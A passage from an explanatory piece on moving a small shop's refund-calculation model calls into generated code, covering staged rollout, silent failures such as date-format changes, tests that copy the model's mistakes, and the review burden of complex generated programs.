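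A shop that already runs the five-call version doesn't need to replace it all at once. It should start with the date rule, because mistakes there lead to payments of the wrong amount. The shop could run the new code alongside the model for a week, without letting the code issue payments, and have a clerk look at every case where the two disagree. Some disagreements will come from bugs in the new code and others from model errors nobody had noticed. A few of the cases where the two agree need checking as well, since both could be wrong in the same way.

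### How this approach fails

Code can keep running without reporting an error when it receives input its author did not foresee. Suppose the shop changes couriers, and the new courier writes April 3 as 03/04 where the old one wrote 04/03. The program will read the date as March 4 and may pay half the price, or nothing, to a customer owed a full refund. A language model might detect the change or make the same mistake.

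Simple limits catch some of these cases. The shop's code could reject any delivery date in the future or before the order date. The insurance example in *Compiled AI* has a similar check, which sends a case to a person if the model extracts a blood-sugar reading outside a plausible range. Neither check would catch a wrong value within its limits.

Sending unfamiliar cases to a model offers broader protection, but the project then has to maintain both the code and the model. The model needs much the same upkeep even if it handles only one case in a hundred. For a small project, maintaining both could be more work than leaving the original model call in place.

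Turning a model's behaviour into code can also make its mistakes permanent, and tests may not catch them if they are based on the same behaviour. Malik's system generates tests automatically from the agent's successful runs, so a mistake that nobody noticed in those runs would become an expected result in the tests. The same could happen if a shop used its model's past refund amounts to check new code. The expected answers should come from the refund policy, or from a person who has read it.

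Finally, a project can end up with code that nobody understands. The programs in *Compiled AI* had an average of 23.8 independent routes through them, compared with 8 for code written by people, so a reviewer would have about three times as many to check. A busy reviewer may over-rely on the model at build time by approving the code without following every route.

Some teams may decide that they don't need to understand code that passes its tests, because a model can rewrite it whenever the policy changes. This is reasonable for a small function with exact answers, but only if somebody who understands the policy has checked the tests. For the refund rule, a clerk who cannot program could check them as a short table of delivery dates and refund amounts, including days 30, 31, 60 and 61, where the refund changes.
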